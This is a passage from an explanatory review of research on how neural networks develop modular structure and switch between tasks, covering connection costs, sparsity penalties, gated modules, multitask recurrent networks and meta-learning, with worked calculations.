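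It is still hard to say how much of the speed came from modularity. The connection cost also left the networks with fewer units and connections, and it remained in place after the goal changed. Evolution has fewer things to adjust in a smaller network, whether or not the network is modular. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that connection costs also produce hierarchy, which improved adaptation in their simulations even after they controlled for modularity.

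Clune and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Modularity also rose when they counted connections instead of measuring their length, but not when they replaced the cost with a random number. The modularity score stayed at 0.35 when they scrambled the positions of the inputs, so the modules didn't depend on the left pixels being close together. Combining connection costs with alternating goals produced more modularity than either alone.

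Networks with a connection cost also became more modular when the task was to report whether any four pixels were on, which doesn't divide into parts. The increase was smaller than on the retina task, but it means that a connection cost can create structural modules that don't match any subtasks.

Unlike weight decay, a connection cost doesn't depend on a connection's strength. A weight of 0.01 adds the same penalty as a weight of 1, whereas under weight decay it adds one ten-thousandth as much. Removing a weak connection therefore reduces the connection cost substantially but barely changes the weight decay penalty. Connection costs can also work with gradient descent. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that reinforcement-learning networks had much less isolated modules without them.

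### How sparse the connections must be

Even if weight decay removed many of the connections between two parts of a network, the parts might not specialise. Béna and Goodman, in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, an earlier version of their study of two-module networks, used 100 units in each module. They set the share p of possible connections between the modules, from all 10,000 in each direction down to one. The training algorithm could move these connections around but had to keep the same number. For this design, the modularity score is

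Q = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p)

so 0.5 is the highest possible value. One measure of specialisation, based on which weights a network needs to recognise each digit, rose substantially only above about Q = 0.4, when fewer than 11 per cent of the connections remained. The other two measures began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when fewer than 1 per cent remained.

Béna and Goodman imposed these limits directly, so the experiment doesn't test weight decay. It does show how much weight decay would have to reduce the connections between the modules if that were the only way it separated their functions. A hundred connections in each direction were enough to keep the two modules' functions entangled by two of the three measures, and weight decay would weaken those connections only if the network didn't need them.

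### Noise that grows with activity

Qian and colleagues also trained their four-function networks with an L2 penalty, and the networks still mixed the signals.

They came to the L2 penalty by asking what happens if units are noisy. If every hidden unit in a network with one hidden layer adds noise of a fixed size σ to its output, the expected squared error rises by

σ² Σ W²

where W runs over the outgoing weights. This is an L2 penalty. Rotating the signals, for example from two digits to their sum and difference, leaves it unchanged, so it gives no reason to keep signals separate.

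If the noise grows with a unit's activity h, the extra error becomes

σ² Σ W² |h|^α

with α = 1 or 2, depending on how fast the noise grows. Training with this kind of noise produced four clear groups of connections, one for each function. So did training without noise but with the matching penalty, which is large when a unit is both active and strongly connected. Networks without a nonlinearity did not form modules under the α = 2 noise, and saturating units, whose output levels off for large inputs, gave weaker modules than rectified ones.

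This helps answer the forum question about dropout. Randomly silencing a unit removes all of its activity, so dropout acts like noise that grows with activity. Qian and colleagues found that silencing 5 per cent of the units at each step also produced modular connections. Dropout therefore acts as a penalty on connections, but the penalty depends on how active the units are, and this dependence seems to be what an L2 penalty lacks.

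An L1 penalty produced sparse connections, but they were not modular by the study's measure. This is surprising because mixing increased the L1 penalty in the two-digit calculation. One possible reason is the measure itself. An L1 penalty can leave many units with no connections, and Qian and colleagues report that the high sparsity it produced made their clustering measure unstable in deeper networks.

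Even with the successful penalty, the number of training examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of separate functions. Stronger noise made networks more modular but less accurate.

### Sparse penalties on several tasks at once

Shi and colleagues looked for functional modules instead of clusters of connections. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 units to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same two numbers, a and b. Each network learned all five calculations together, with separate output units for each.

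After training, they set each weight to zero in turn and recorded how much each of the five outputs changed. For each calculation, they kept only the most important weights, at most a quarter of each layer, and deleted the rest. They also scored how concentrated each weight's influence was on one calculation, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete specialisation. In the third block of hidden weights, the median score over 30 runs was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a strong L1 penalty. The first block remained much less specialised, so the networks seem to have shared early processing across calculations and separated the later steps. Some of this separation may come from the separate output units, which lie closest to the third block.

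With the same coefficient, an L2 penalty gave less specialised weights in the later blocks than an L1 penalty. The subnetworks for each calculation were larger with L2, but performed worse on their own. However, using the same coefficient doesn't make the two penalties equally strong. L2 pulls a weight of 0.05 towards zero only a tenth as strongly as L1 does. A larger L2 coefficient might have narrowed the gap, although it still wouldn't have produced exact zeros.

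Shi and colleagues also tested whether the subnetworks could be reused. They computed a(a + b) without any retraining by feeding the addition subnetwork's answer for a + b into the multiplication subnetwork together with a. With the stronger L1 penalties, this worked at least as well as the full network. It also worked without a penalty, but the subnetworks were much larger. The researchers chose the order of the steps and carried the answers between them, so the result shows that the parts are reusable but doesn't show that the network had learned to reuse them.

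Their networks used the Adam optimiser with the penalty in the loss, so even the L2 version was not quite ordinary weight decay. Tomoda and colleagues made a more direct comparison and found that an L2 penalty made the connections slightly more modular. But all their networks also had the penalty on shared information, which divided the units by function even without the L2 penalty. Qian and colleagues come closest to testing an L2 penalty by itself, and they found no modules. None of these experiments changed the goal and compared how quickly networks adapted with and without weight decay.

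## Can gradient descent learn both the modules and the switch between them?

In the digit task, changing the two final weights is enough to switch goals, but gradient descent also disturbs the recognisers, which are already correct. One remedy is to let the final weights learn faster. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) tests a version of this remedy in which neither the modules nor their gates are correct at the start, so gradient descent has to learn both together.

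### Fast gates over slow weights

Their basic network is linear. It has P modules, each a table of weights Wₚ, and each module has its own gate cₚ, a single number. For an input x, the network's output is

y = c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x + … + c_P W_P x

Each task m is also a table of weights, Tₘ, and the correct output is Tₘx. The main experiment had two modules and two unrelated tasks, with 20 inputs and 10 outputs. The tasks alternated in blocks, and the network received no cue about which task was current or when it changed. The loss was

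L = ½‖Tₘx − y‖² + ½λ₁(Σ|cₚ| − 1)² + λ₂ Σ max(0, −cₚ)

The first term is the error, averaged over a batch of inputs. The second keeps the sizes of the gates adding up to about 1, and the third discourages negative gates. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of these penalties. Gradient descent changes the gates and the weights at different speeds:

τ_c · dcₚ/dt = −∂L/∂cₚ

τ_w · dWₚ/dt = −∂L/∂Wₚ

Here t is training time, and a larger τ means slower learning. With τ_c = 0.03 and τ_w = 1.3, the gates learned about 43 times as fast as the weights. Each block lasted one unit of time.

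The penalties don't force the modules to specialise. Both gates can stay at ½ while both modules learn the current task. This is roughly what happened in the first few blocks, when gradient descent retrained both modules after every change of task. Later, each module specialised in one task, and the network switched tasks mostly by changing the gates.

Sandbrink and colleagues measured how long the network took to bring its error down to 0.1 after a change. This time fell over the 20 blocks. A control network, whose gates had no penalties and changed as slowly as its weights, kept rewriting its modules and did not speed up in this way. In a separate comparison over 30 blocks, control networks of this kind became slower with practice.

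### How the gates and weights reinforce each other

We can reduce the network to a much smaller one in which two numbers describe how strongly each module performs tasks A and B. When the modules have specialised, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). If the gates are set to task A, with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0, the output is (1, 0). When the task changes to B, the target becomes (0, 1) and the error ε, the target minus the output, is (−1, 1).

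Leaving out the penalties, the updates are

τ_c · dcₚ/dt = wₚ · ε

τ_w · dwₚ/dt = cₚ ε

The first gate therefore gets a push of −1 and the second a push of +1, which is the right change. The second module's weights get no push because its gate is closed. The first module's weights get a push of (−1, 1), which would overwrite task A with task B. But the first gate closes much faster than these weights change, and once it closes, the push on them disappears.

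If the modules had only partly specialised, with w₁ = (0.6, 0.4) and w₂ = (0.4, 0.6), the same error would push the gates by only −0.2 and +0.2. If both modules performed only task A, the error would push both gates by −1. Closing them would remove the output for task A without producing the output for the new task, so the weights would have to change.

This creates a feedback loop. A small difference between the modules moves the gates apart, and the more open gate gives its module a larger share of the learning on the current task. The modules then become more different, so the gates move faster at the next switch. The penalty on the gates' total strengthens the loop, since opening one gate tends to close the other.

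Sandbrink and colleagues also calculated how well fast gates protect the modules. Let g be the difference between the gates, c₁ − c₂, and let s measure how far the modules have specialised, from 0 for no difference between them to 1 for complete specialisation. If a switch starts from complete specialisation and the two tasks are treated symmetrically, then

s = √(1 − (τ_c/2τ_w)(1 − g²))

Specialisation is lowest halfway through the switch, when g = 0. With the time constants above, s falls only to 0.994. If gates and weights learn at the same speed, it falls to 0.71. The formula covers only the difference between the modules, so it does not capture any change that moves both of them towards the current task.

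The control network differed in two ways at once, and fast gates would speed up many kinds of adaptation even without modules. The successful runs give better evidence that structure matters, because switching became faster as the modules came to match the tasks, even though the gates' learning rate never changed. Part of this speedup may come from the weights growing, since they started close to zero and small weights produce small gradients for the gates.

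### What specialisation requires

To separate the conditions for specialisation, Sandbrink and colleagues varied the block length together with either the speed of the gates or the strength of the penalties, keeping total training time the same. Specialisation occurred only when the gates were fast enough, the penalties strong enough and the blocks long enough.

The need for long blocks is surprising because, to a first approximation, each block exactly reverses what the network learned in the one before. The modules specialise because the gates move apart during a block, which has an effect that isn't reversed. Early in training, this effect grows with the square of the block length. Doubling the length therefore quadruples the gain from each pair of blocks but halves the number of pairs, so the modules specialise twice as fast overall. This calculation assumes that blocks are much shorter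 than the gates' time constant, but the blocks in the main experiment were about 33 times as long as the time constant. It therefore explains the direction of the block-length effect better than its size.

Long blocks also give the gates time to adjust after the task changes. No fixed setting can perform both tasks, as with "and" and "or" in the retina task, so the network has to adapt after every switch.

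The number of modules matters too. With fewer modules than tasks, the network can't store all the tasks. With four modules for two tasks, the network spread each task over several modules and left several gates open at once. After an L2 penalty was added on the modules' weights, two modules specialised and the gates of the other two fell to zero.

Unlike in the earlier calculation for ordinary units, an L2 penalty discourages duplicates here because the gates are limited. If two identical modules share a task with gates of ½ each, each module needs weights as large as those of a single module with a gate of 1, so the sum of squared weights doubles.

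### New combinations of old tasks

A further experiment trained three modules on tasks A, B and C in turn, then switched to the sums A + B, A + C and B + C. The network with fast, bounded gates learned these new tasks much faster than the control. It kept its three modules, closed the gate for the task missing from the sum and opened the other two equally. In another version, each new task took some of its outputs from one old task and the rest from another. This needed a separate gate for every output of every module, 18 in all, and the network again adapted quickly.

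These new goals suited the network because each correct answer was an exact combination of things it had already learned. A harder test reversed the order, training the network only on the three sums and never on A, B or C alone. The modules still came to match A, B and C, although the network could have given each sum its own module. Csordás and colleagues failed to find this kind of reuse in their adding networks. Here, though, the experimenters supplied the gates and the right number of modules.

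The tasks in most of these experiments were unrelated. When Sandbrink and colleagues made two tasks increasingly similar, the modules gradually became less specialised.

### Image networks with gates

To test a nonlinear network, Sandbrink and colleagues trained a convolutional network to about 90 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits. They then fed its 64-unit last hidden layer into two gated modules. One task used the normal labels, and the other renumbered them so that the even digits became 0 to 4 and the odd digits became 5 to 9. After the first few switches, the gated network quickly regained its accuracy each time the normal labels returned, while the control had to relearn them.

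It also worked on pictures of clothes with two alternative numberings. Switching was about equally fast with the numbering that left two of the ten labels unchanged and the one that left five. In all these tests the earlier layers had already learned to recognise the pictures, so the modules only had to learn which label to attach. The gates also learned 2,000 times as fast as the weights. Sandbrink and colleagues describe the digit experiment as a limited proof of concept.

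In *Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning*, Njupoun, Richards and colleagues (2026) trained networks with gates in every layer. Their method works out a desired activity for each layer, then calculates the gates that come closest to producing it, rather than learning the gates by gradient descent. It sets any gate with too little effect to exactly zero. The shared weights learn more slowly, using other examples.

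The networks learned to tell apart pairs of digits, such as 3 and 4, then 5 and 6. After training, the researchers froze the weights and used 64 labelled examples to set the gates for each test. Accuracy was 97.8 per cent on the pairs used in training and 95.6 per cent on new pairings of familiar digits, such as 3 and 6. On small colour photographs, accuracy on new pairings was 89.5 per cent. Similar tasks also used similar gates.

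A comparable network trained by ordinary gradient descent scored 30.1 per cent on the old pairs of digits. That is worse than guessing between the two digits, so the network was probably answering with digits from other tasks. Some of the gated network's advantage may therefore come from turning off the outputs for digits outside the current pair, which requires no reusable parts. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the gated network must still tell a 3 from a 6, which it never practised as a pair.

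### The race between pathways

Networks trained with gates can learn a shared sub-circuit instead of separate modules. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies when this happens in gated deep linear networks. The experimenters specify which gates are open for each example, and gradient descent learns only the weights. A pathway is a route from input to output through open gates.

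The network received M kinds of input and produced M kinds of output. It had to connect any kind of input to any kind of output, which made M² tasks, all with the same underlying mapping. It could learn a separate pathway for each task or send all the tasks through one shared hidden layer. Both solutions reach zero error.

The shared solution learns faster because more of the examples contribute to each update of its weights. If P tasks share a hidden pathway, the learning speed is proportional to P in the hidden layer and to √P in the layers before and after it. With M = 10, sharing one pathway among all 100 tasks makes the hidden layer learn 100 times faster than it would with dedicated pathways, and the layers before and after it 10 times faster.

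When both kinds of pathway exist in one network, they compete to reduce the same error. In a deep linear network, each layer's gradient is multiplied by the weights in the other layers, so a pathway with tiny weights learns slowly at first and then speeds up as its weights grow. The fastest pathway removes most of the error while the others are still small, which leaves little error to make the others grow.

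The race between pathways clearly affected how well the network did on tasks it had never practised. If training covered only a few kinds of output for each kind of input, shared pathways had little advantage and the network did badly on the missing combinations. Once training covered about 40 per cent of the combinations, the network did nearly as well on the rest as on those it had practised. Saxe and colleagues found the same threshold with rotated pictures and reordered labels, using 10,000 combinations for handwritten digits and 1,600 for colour photographs.

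This worked only when the initial weights were small. Networks with large initial weights learned the combinations they were trained on just as well but failed on the others, because their random starting features were already rich enough to fit the data and training barely changed those features.

Csordás and colleagues blamed the lack of reuse on a routing problem. The gates solve most of that problem, and the networks do reuse modules. But the experimenters set the gates, so the result shows how reuse can develop once a switch exists and leaves open how a network finds the switch.

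### Mixed units in place of clean modules

Ordinary networks with rectified units have a kind of gate, because each unit switches on or off depending on the example. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses this to extend the theory of the race to rectified networks that set their own gates.

The first experiment used four examples that a network could separate in two ways, either with a straight boundary or with a separate pathway for each example. The distance between the two classes determined which solution was faster to learn. The rectified network learned the faster solution each time, so in some cases it learned the more complicated boundary even though a straight one would have worked.

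In Jarvis and colleagues' main task, the network received an object and one of three contexts, and had to output the object's properties. Some properties were the same in every context, and others applied in only one. One group of units was always active, and three other groups were each active in two of the three contexts. Jarvis and colleagues call this structured mixed selectivity. A modular network might instead have one group of units for the shared properties and another for each context, but they found no units that were specific to a context.

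A group active in two contexts learns from twice as many examples as a group active in one. Jarvis and colleagues ruled out most alternative arrangements mathematically and simulated the remaining two. The arrangement with groups active in two contexts learned faster, and its loss closely followed that of the real network. With four and five contexts, the groups were active in all contexts but one. Adding a second hidden layer still did not produce clean modules. The first layer was active for every example, and the second again had groups active in two of the three contexts.

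A small calculation shows what this could mean for switching. Suppose an object has a property only in context 1. Leave out the always-active group, and let A, B and C be the contributions of the groups that are inactive in contexts 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The correct outputs require

context 1: B + C = 1

context 2: A + C = 0

context 3: A + B = 0

The solution is A = −½ and B = C = ½. If the goal then changes so that the object no longer has the property in context 1, and the network retrains only on that context, gradient descent lowers B and C together. At the same small step size, the output changes twice as fast as it would with a single group for context 1. But once B and C reach zero, the outputs in contexts 2 and 3 are both −½ instead of 0. Clean modules would have kept both outputs at 0.

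Mixed units can therefore help the network learn the new goal faster but make it forget more about the others. If the network later has to return to an old goal, this forgetting slows the switch back.

### Networks without designated gates

Sandbrink and colleagues also tried a linear network with two fully connected layers and no built-in modules. They penalised the second layer as they had the gates, and made it learn six times as fast as the first. As before, switching became faster with practice. The units in the first layer specialised in one task or the other, and the second-layer weights acted as gates, selecting different units for each task. Without the penalties, the second layer changed little when the task switched.

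Gradient descent can therefore learn modules and a switch without gates in the design, but it still needed unusual training conditions. Sandbrink and colleagues showed that using the same learning rate throughout, as most networks do, needn't prevent this if each gate controls a large module. The gate sums the gradient contributions from every independent direction in the module, while the weights for each direction receive only their own. In their experiment on increasingly similar tasks, gates and weights had the same learning rate, and the modules still specialised when the tasks were unrelated, though this was a single run. In an ordinary layer, each outgoing weight scales the signal from just one unit, so it would presumably benefit much less from this summing.

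Chance differences at the start of training can also affect the outcome. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, analysed a linear network with two hidden units. For each unit, let λ be the square of its outgoing weight minus the sum of its squared incoming weights. Training at a small learning rate leaves λ unchanged. With standardised inputs, the unit's learning speed depends on

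k = √(4s² + λ²)

where s is the strength of the relationship between input and output. If s = 1, raising λ from 0 to 2 raises k from 2 to 2.83. When one unit has a large enough lead, it finishes learning before the other begins and does the whole task alone. Otherwise they share it. In simulations with nonlinear units, the researchers could make rectified networks specialise, and prevent networks with S-shaped units from doing so, by choosing the starting weights. The same architecture and task can therefore lead to either result.

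Long blocks may be the hardest condition to meet in ordinary training, because each batch usually mixes examples of all the tasks. The fast gates then have no change of task to follow, so the network can only learn a compromise between the tasks unless the input differs from task to task or includes a cue.

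## How does a network with fixed weights switch among many tasks?

If each example includes a cue that identifies the task, training can mix the tasks freely. The trained network then switches tasks when the cue changes, without any change to its weights. Neuroscientists use such networks to study how one brain circuit could perform many tasks. The Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* describes a 2019 study in which Guangyu Robert Yang, Xiao-Jing Wang and others at New York University trained each recurrent network on 20 small tasks at once. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) simplified the inputs, kept 15 of the tasks and worked out how the networks perform them.

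### The rule input

In most of the tasks, the stimulus is a direction on a circle, and the network responds by pointing. In MemoryPro, the stimulus disappears, and after a delay the network points to where it was. In MemoryAnti, the network points the opposite way. Other tasks require an immediate response, a choice of the stronger of two stimuli, or a judgment about whether two stimuli fall in the same half of the circle.

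The network of Driscoll and colleagues has 20 inputs. One tells it to wait and drops to zero when it should respond. Four carry the angles and strengths of two stimuli. The other 15 are rule inputs, one per task, and on each trial the rule input for the current task is 1 and the rest are 0. At each time step the list of activities h changes to

h ← 0.8h + 0.2σ(W_rec h + W_in u + b + noise)

where u is the list of inputs, W_rec and W_in are the recurrent and input weights, b is a list of constants, and σ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) is the softplus function.

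The rule input doesn't change during a trial, so it only adds a constant to each unit's input. In a linear network, this would shift the activity but leave the response to the stimulus unchanged. With softplus units, the constant also sets how strongly each unit responds to changes in its input, so the rule input acts as a set of gates. The slope of softplus is 0.5 at x = 0 and about 0.007 at x = −5, so a rule input that pushes a unit from 0 to −5 makes it about 75 times less sensitive to small changes in its input.

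Yang's team found this kind of gating in two tasks that use the same pair of stimulus channels. One task depends only on the first channel, and the other only on the second. The rule input for the second task had strong negative weights onto the units that processed the first channel, and these units went silent.

### Clusters of units

To find out which units served which tasks, the New York team calculated each unit's task variance, the variance of its activity across the stimuli in a task. A unit with activities of 0, 1, 2 and 1 for four directions has a variance of 0.5. A unit that stays at 1 has a variance of 0 and carries no information about the direction. The team then grouped units that had high variance in the same tasks, which gave about a dozen clusters.

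Silencing a cluster usually harmed a family of related tasks. Silencing one cluster, for example, mainly harmed tasks with an opposite response. In the pair of tasks with two channels, silencing the units for one channel ruined the task that relied on it and left the other task intact. Silencing a third group, active in both tasks, harmed all the simple decision tasks. So the network had specialised parts and a shared one. This fits the results of Csordás and colleagues, whose networks shared weights mainly between tasks that, like these, had the same inputs and outputs.

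Whether clusters appeared depended mostly on the units' activation function. The New York team trained 256 networks with different settings. Among those that learned all the tasks, more than 80 per cent with softplus or rectified units had over five clusters. About 80 per cent with saturating units (tanh, or tanh with negative values set to zero) had two, the fewest the method could return.

Driscoll and colleagues found a similar organisation in tanh networks, but it didn't line up with single units, which agrees with the later re-analysis by Saha and colleagues. They suggest that computations that might disturb each other need perpendicular directions in the network's activity. If activities can't be negative, two patterns of activity are perpendicular only when no unit is active in both. If negative values are allowed, perpendicular patterns can share units, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. Driscoll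 and colleagues also used an L2 penalty on the weights and a penalty on activity, which discourages units from being active when they aren't needed. Unlike Shi and colleagues in their sparsity study, they added nothing designed to produce modules, but the penalties may have influenced where the boundaries between clusters fell.

### Training the tasks in sequence

Yang's team also trained networks on a smaller set of tasks one after another. Ordinary training erased much of what the networks had learned earlier. A continual-learning technique, which resists changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, preserved more of it. With this technique, the networks could still remember a direction after learning five further tasks, but they were much slower to learn the two hardest tasks, which had competing channels.

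Protecting old weights also changed how the units divided the work. For two tasks A and B, the team scored each unit by

(V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

where V_A and V_B are its variances in the two tasks. A unit with variances of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8, and one that serves both tasks equally scores 0. For the two tasks with competing channels, networks without protection had three groups of units, with scores near −1, 0 and 1. In the protected networks, most units scored near 0.

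The Simons Foundation article attributes this mixing to learning tasks in sequence, which gives extra functions to units that already have one. But the networks without protection for old skills also learned in sequence, and they kept their three groups. Networks in which only some of the weights could change were similarly mixed. Protecting old skills therefore seems to matter more than learning in sequence. A network that has to keep old skills can't freely reorganise its units for each new task.

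### Dynamical motifs

Clusters show which units take part in a task but not what those units do. Driscoll and colleagues therefore looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that the update rule leaves unchanged or nearly unchanged while the inputs stay constant. Some fixed points attract nearby activity and others repel it, so together they determine where the activity goes. A dynamical motif is a recurring pattern of activity over time, organised around such points, that carries out one computation. In The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, Sussillo compares motifs to kitchen tools, which a cook combines differently for different meals.

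The network stores an angle as a position on a ring of fixed points. If the activity is at the 30° position, it stays there, and if noise pushes it off the ring, it returns to the ring. Noise along the ring isn't corrected, which is why the ring can hold any angle. While the network waits, the ring lies in directions that have no effect on the output through the output weights. When the waiting signal drops to zero, the ring rotates into directions that affect the output, and the network points.

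In a network trained on both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the two tasks share this ring. They differ while the stimulus is on, when the network has two attracting fixed points with a repelling one between them. The rule input changes where the activity starts and slightly moves the repelling point, so the activity goes to one side in MemoryPro and to the other in MemoryAnti. A stimulus at 30° leads to the 30° position on the ring in MemoryPro and to the 210° position in MemoryAnti. From then on, both tasks use the same mechanisms for memory and response.

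To test whether two tasks share a motif, Driscoll and colleagues blended their inputs in steps of 5 per cent and followed the fixed points. If a point moves smoothly from one task to the other and stays equally stable, they count it as the same point in both tasks. The network never saw the blended inputs in training, so training did not force the path to be smooth. A sudden jump suggests two separate motifs, but a different way of blending the inputs might have avoided the jump, so the method is better at showing that tasks share a motif than that they don't.

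The 15-task networks reused several motifs. Tasks that required an exact angle shared a ring, while two tasks that required only knowing which half of the circle the angle was in shared a pair of fixed points, one for each half. That pair discards the exact angle, so it wouldn't help with a new task that required one. Some tasks also had parts of their own. For example, the task of checking whether two directions match shared little with the other tasks.

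This organisation came from training. Driscoll and colleagues trained three networks for each of 48 combinations of settings. The pattern of similarities between tasks matched much more closely among trained networks than between trained and untrained ones. Networks that were almost ten times as large and had no noise still shared motifs across tasks, so a shortage of units can't explain the sharing.

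The effects of the lesions matched the motifs. Silencing one cluster harmed only tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro, it barely moved the fixed points while the stimulus was on, but it stopped the ring from rotating far enough to control the output. Silencing another cluster disrupted MemoryAnti but hardly changed the fixed points in MemoryPro. However, the clusters did not match the motifs exactly. For two of the memory motifs, Driscoll and colleagues had to silence two neighbouring clusters together, because the clustering method had separated them arbitrarily.

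### Learning a new task from old motifs

Driscoll and colleagues then tested whether motifs a network has already learned help it learn a new task. They trained networks on the 14 tasks other than MemoryAnti, froze the weights and added a rule input for MemoryAnti. Gradient descent could change only the weights from this new input to each unit, which in a network with 256 units are 256 of about 72,000 parameters. The new input is zero during the old tasks, apart from noise, so learning MemoryAnti couldn't damage performance on them.

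Networks already trained on 14 tasks learned MemoryAnti quickly. To find out which earlier training mattered, the researchers repeated the test with only two tasks in the first phase, using five networks for each version. One pair combined DelayAnti, in which the stimulus stays on, for practice at the opposite response, with MemoryPro for practice at memory. Networks trained on this pair learned MemoryAnti about as fast and as well as those trained on all 14 tasks. When DelayPro replaced DelayAnti, the networks had no practice at the opposite response, and learning was slow and varied between networks. Networks with no earlier training also learned much more slowly or failed to learn the task.

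This comparison is fairer than the one between image networks trained on alternating and fixed goals, because the two groups here differed only in which two tasks they practised. It doesn't completely separate structure from experience, since DelayAnti also resembles the new task more closely than DelayPro does. But the fixed points show what the networks reused. Networks that had practised DelayAnti reused its stimulus motif for MemoryAnti, along with the memory ring from MemoryPro. Networks that hadn't practised DelayAnti also reused the ring, but they built a new motif for the opposite response, using only the new rule input.

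When the researchers held out each task in turn, nearly all the tasks benefited early in learning, though tasks with unusual motifs benefited less. On the two direction-matching tasks, the frozen networks also ended up worse than networks trained from scratch with all their weights free. A new constant input can redirect existing computations and sometimes create one, but it can't supply every computation a new task needs.

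Yang's team had tried switching without any learning. In the team's Go task, the network waits for a signal and then points towards the stimulus. Dly Go is similar, but the stimulus disappears and a delay follows before the signal. Anti is Go with the response reversed. The team added and subtracted the rule inputs for these tasks like numbers, and the combination

Anti + (Dly Go − Go)

made the network perform well on Dly Anti, which is Dly Go with the response reversed. Other combinations failed, including one for the matching tasks. The network had already practised Dly Anti under its own rule input, so this shows that the rules are organised in an orderly way but not that the network can perform a task it has never met.

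### When separation appears

These networks received simple inputs, with the angle, the channel and the rule on separate lines. Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, asked how much modules depend on this input format. They trained feedforward networks with one hidden layer to classify stimuli by different rules in two contexts. Each stimulus had three relevant yes-or-no features and four irrelevant ones.

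Suppose a shopper wants ripe fruit to eat now and unripe fruit to eat later. Let r be 1 for ripe and −1 for unripe, and let c be 1 for now and −1 for later. The shopper should take the fruit when r and c are equal. No weighted sum αr + βc + γ is positive in exactly those cases, because adding the two sums that must be positive gives 2γ > 0, while adding the two that must be negative gives 2γ < 0. The hidden layer therefore has to combine the features. One way is to have some units active only when the fruit is for now and others only when it is for later. A weighted sum within each group is then enough to make the choice.

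When each feature had its own input direction, the hidden layer split into such groups, whether the network had one task or many. Johnston and Fusi call this explicit modularity. At the other extreme, the inputs responded to particular combinations of features, such as "ripe and now", and varied along far more independent directions. The output could then be a weighted sum of the inputs, with no need for the hidden layer. No modules appeared when there were few tasks, but with more tasks the two contexts moved into separate subspaces, although individual units were active in both.

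Johnston and Fusi explain the change by which part of the input a network learns from faster. They trained some networks on only the simple part and others on only the mixed part. Groups of units began to disappear at about the point where the mixed part became faster to learn from. Adding irrelevant features slowed learning from the mixed part, and explicit modules then survived over a wider range of inputs.

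Trained networks also learned a third context. When its rules matched those of an old context, networks with simple inputs, which had modules, learned faster. When the rules were new and random, networks with highly mixed inputs learned faster. Simple inputs could explain the first result even if the modules had no effect. Practising more tasks produced separate subspaces even with mixed inputs, but it had much less effect on how fast the networks learned the related context. The experiment therefore links modularity to fast switching without showing that one causes the other.

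### Sharing and interference

Sharing a motif should speed up learning, as sharing pathways did in Saxe and colleagues' work. That could explain why large networks share motifs even though they have room for separate copies. Driscoll and colleagues attribute the sharing mainly to subtasks that the tasks have in common, but they allow that gradient descent may also contribute.

The drawback is that a shared part can hold only one thing at a time. Suppose two tasks have to remember 0° and 90° at once. On a single ring, the activity has to settle at one position. If the two stimuli add with equal strength, it settles at 45°, which is wrong for both. Two rings would solve the problem, but each would learn only from its own task. This calculation is an illustration, because the recurrent networks had one active task per trial, so this conflict never arose.

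Tasks can still run at the same time if they need the same information. Johnston and Fusi's networks made up to 20 classifications of each stimulus at once from the same hidden layer. Sharing causes interference only when two tasks need different contents in the same place, or when retraining alters a motif that other tasks rely on. Freezing the recurrent weights prevents the second problem, but the network then does worse on tasks that need a new motif.

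The part a network reuses to switch tasks quickly can be a pattern of activity rather than a separate group of units. Many tasks use the memory ring, though in tanh networks no distinct set of units contains it. A new task can use the ring once a few hundred input weights have been trained. Driscoll and colleagues protected the ring by freezing all the other weights, whereas ordinary retraining can also change the weights that maintain it.

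## What does a short retraining phase change inside a trained network?

In ordinary retraining, gradient descent can change every weight, so researchers have to find out afterwards which weights changed and whether the new skill depends on parts the network already had.

### Networks trained to adapt

Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks so that it can learn the next one quickly. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a well-known method called MAML. For each practice task, an inner loop starts from a shared set of weights θ and takes one or a few gradient steps on a handful of examples. An outer loop then adjusts θ to reduce the loss that remains after those steps, measured on fresh examples and added up over the tasks:

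minimise Σ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ))

Here Lᵢ is the loss on task i and α is the step size of the inner loop.

A short retraining phase could work because the starting weights allow large, useful changes throughout the network within a few steps, or because they already compute features that suit all the tasks, so that little more than the last layer has to change. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) used MiniImageNet, a standard set of photographs, to test which of these happens. Each test task had five classes that the network had not seen before, with either one or five labelled examples of each. The output units stood for different classes in each task, so the last layer always needed new weights.

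When Raghu and colleagues let every layer adapt, accuracy was 46.9 per cent with one example per class and 63.1 per cent with five. Guessing would give 20 per cent. When they froze all four earlier layers and let only the last one adapt, accuracy was 46.3 and 61.0 per cent, so the network kept about 98 and 95 per cent of its accuracy above chance. Even with nothing frozen, activity in the earlier layers hardly changed during adaptation. The similarity between activity before and after was above 0.9 in those layers, where 1 means identical, and below 0.5 in the last layer.

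The researchers could even skip the gradient steps. They removed the last layer and classified each new picture by how closely its features matched those of the labelled examples. Networks trained with a variant of MAML that adapts only the last layer reached 48.0 and 62.2 per cent accuracy this way.

The quality of the features depended on how the network had been trained. With one example per class and the same matching method, networks trained with MAML scored 48.4 per cent, and networks trained to classify all the training classes in the usual way scored 39.7 per cent. Networks trained on all the small tasks at once, without any adaptation, scored 26.5 per cent, below the 32.9 per cent of an untrained network with random weights. When training on all the tasks at once, the same output unit could stand for a dog in one task and an aeroplane in another, and the network received no information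 about which task it was doing. These contradictory labels probably explain the poor features.

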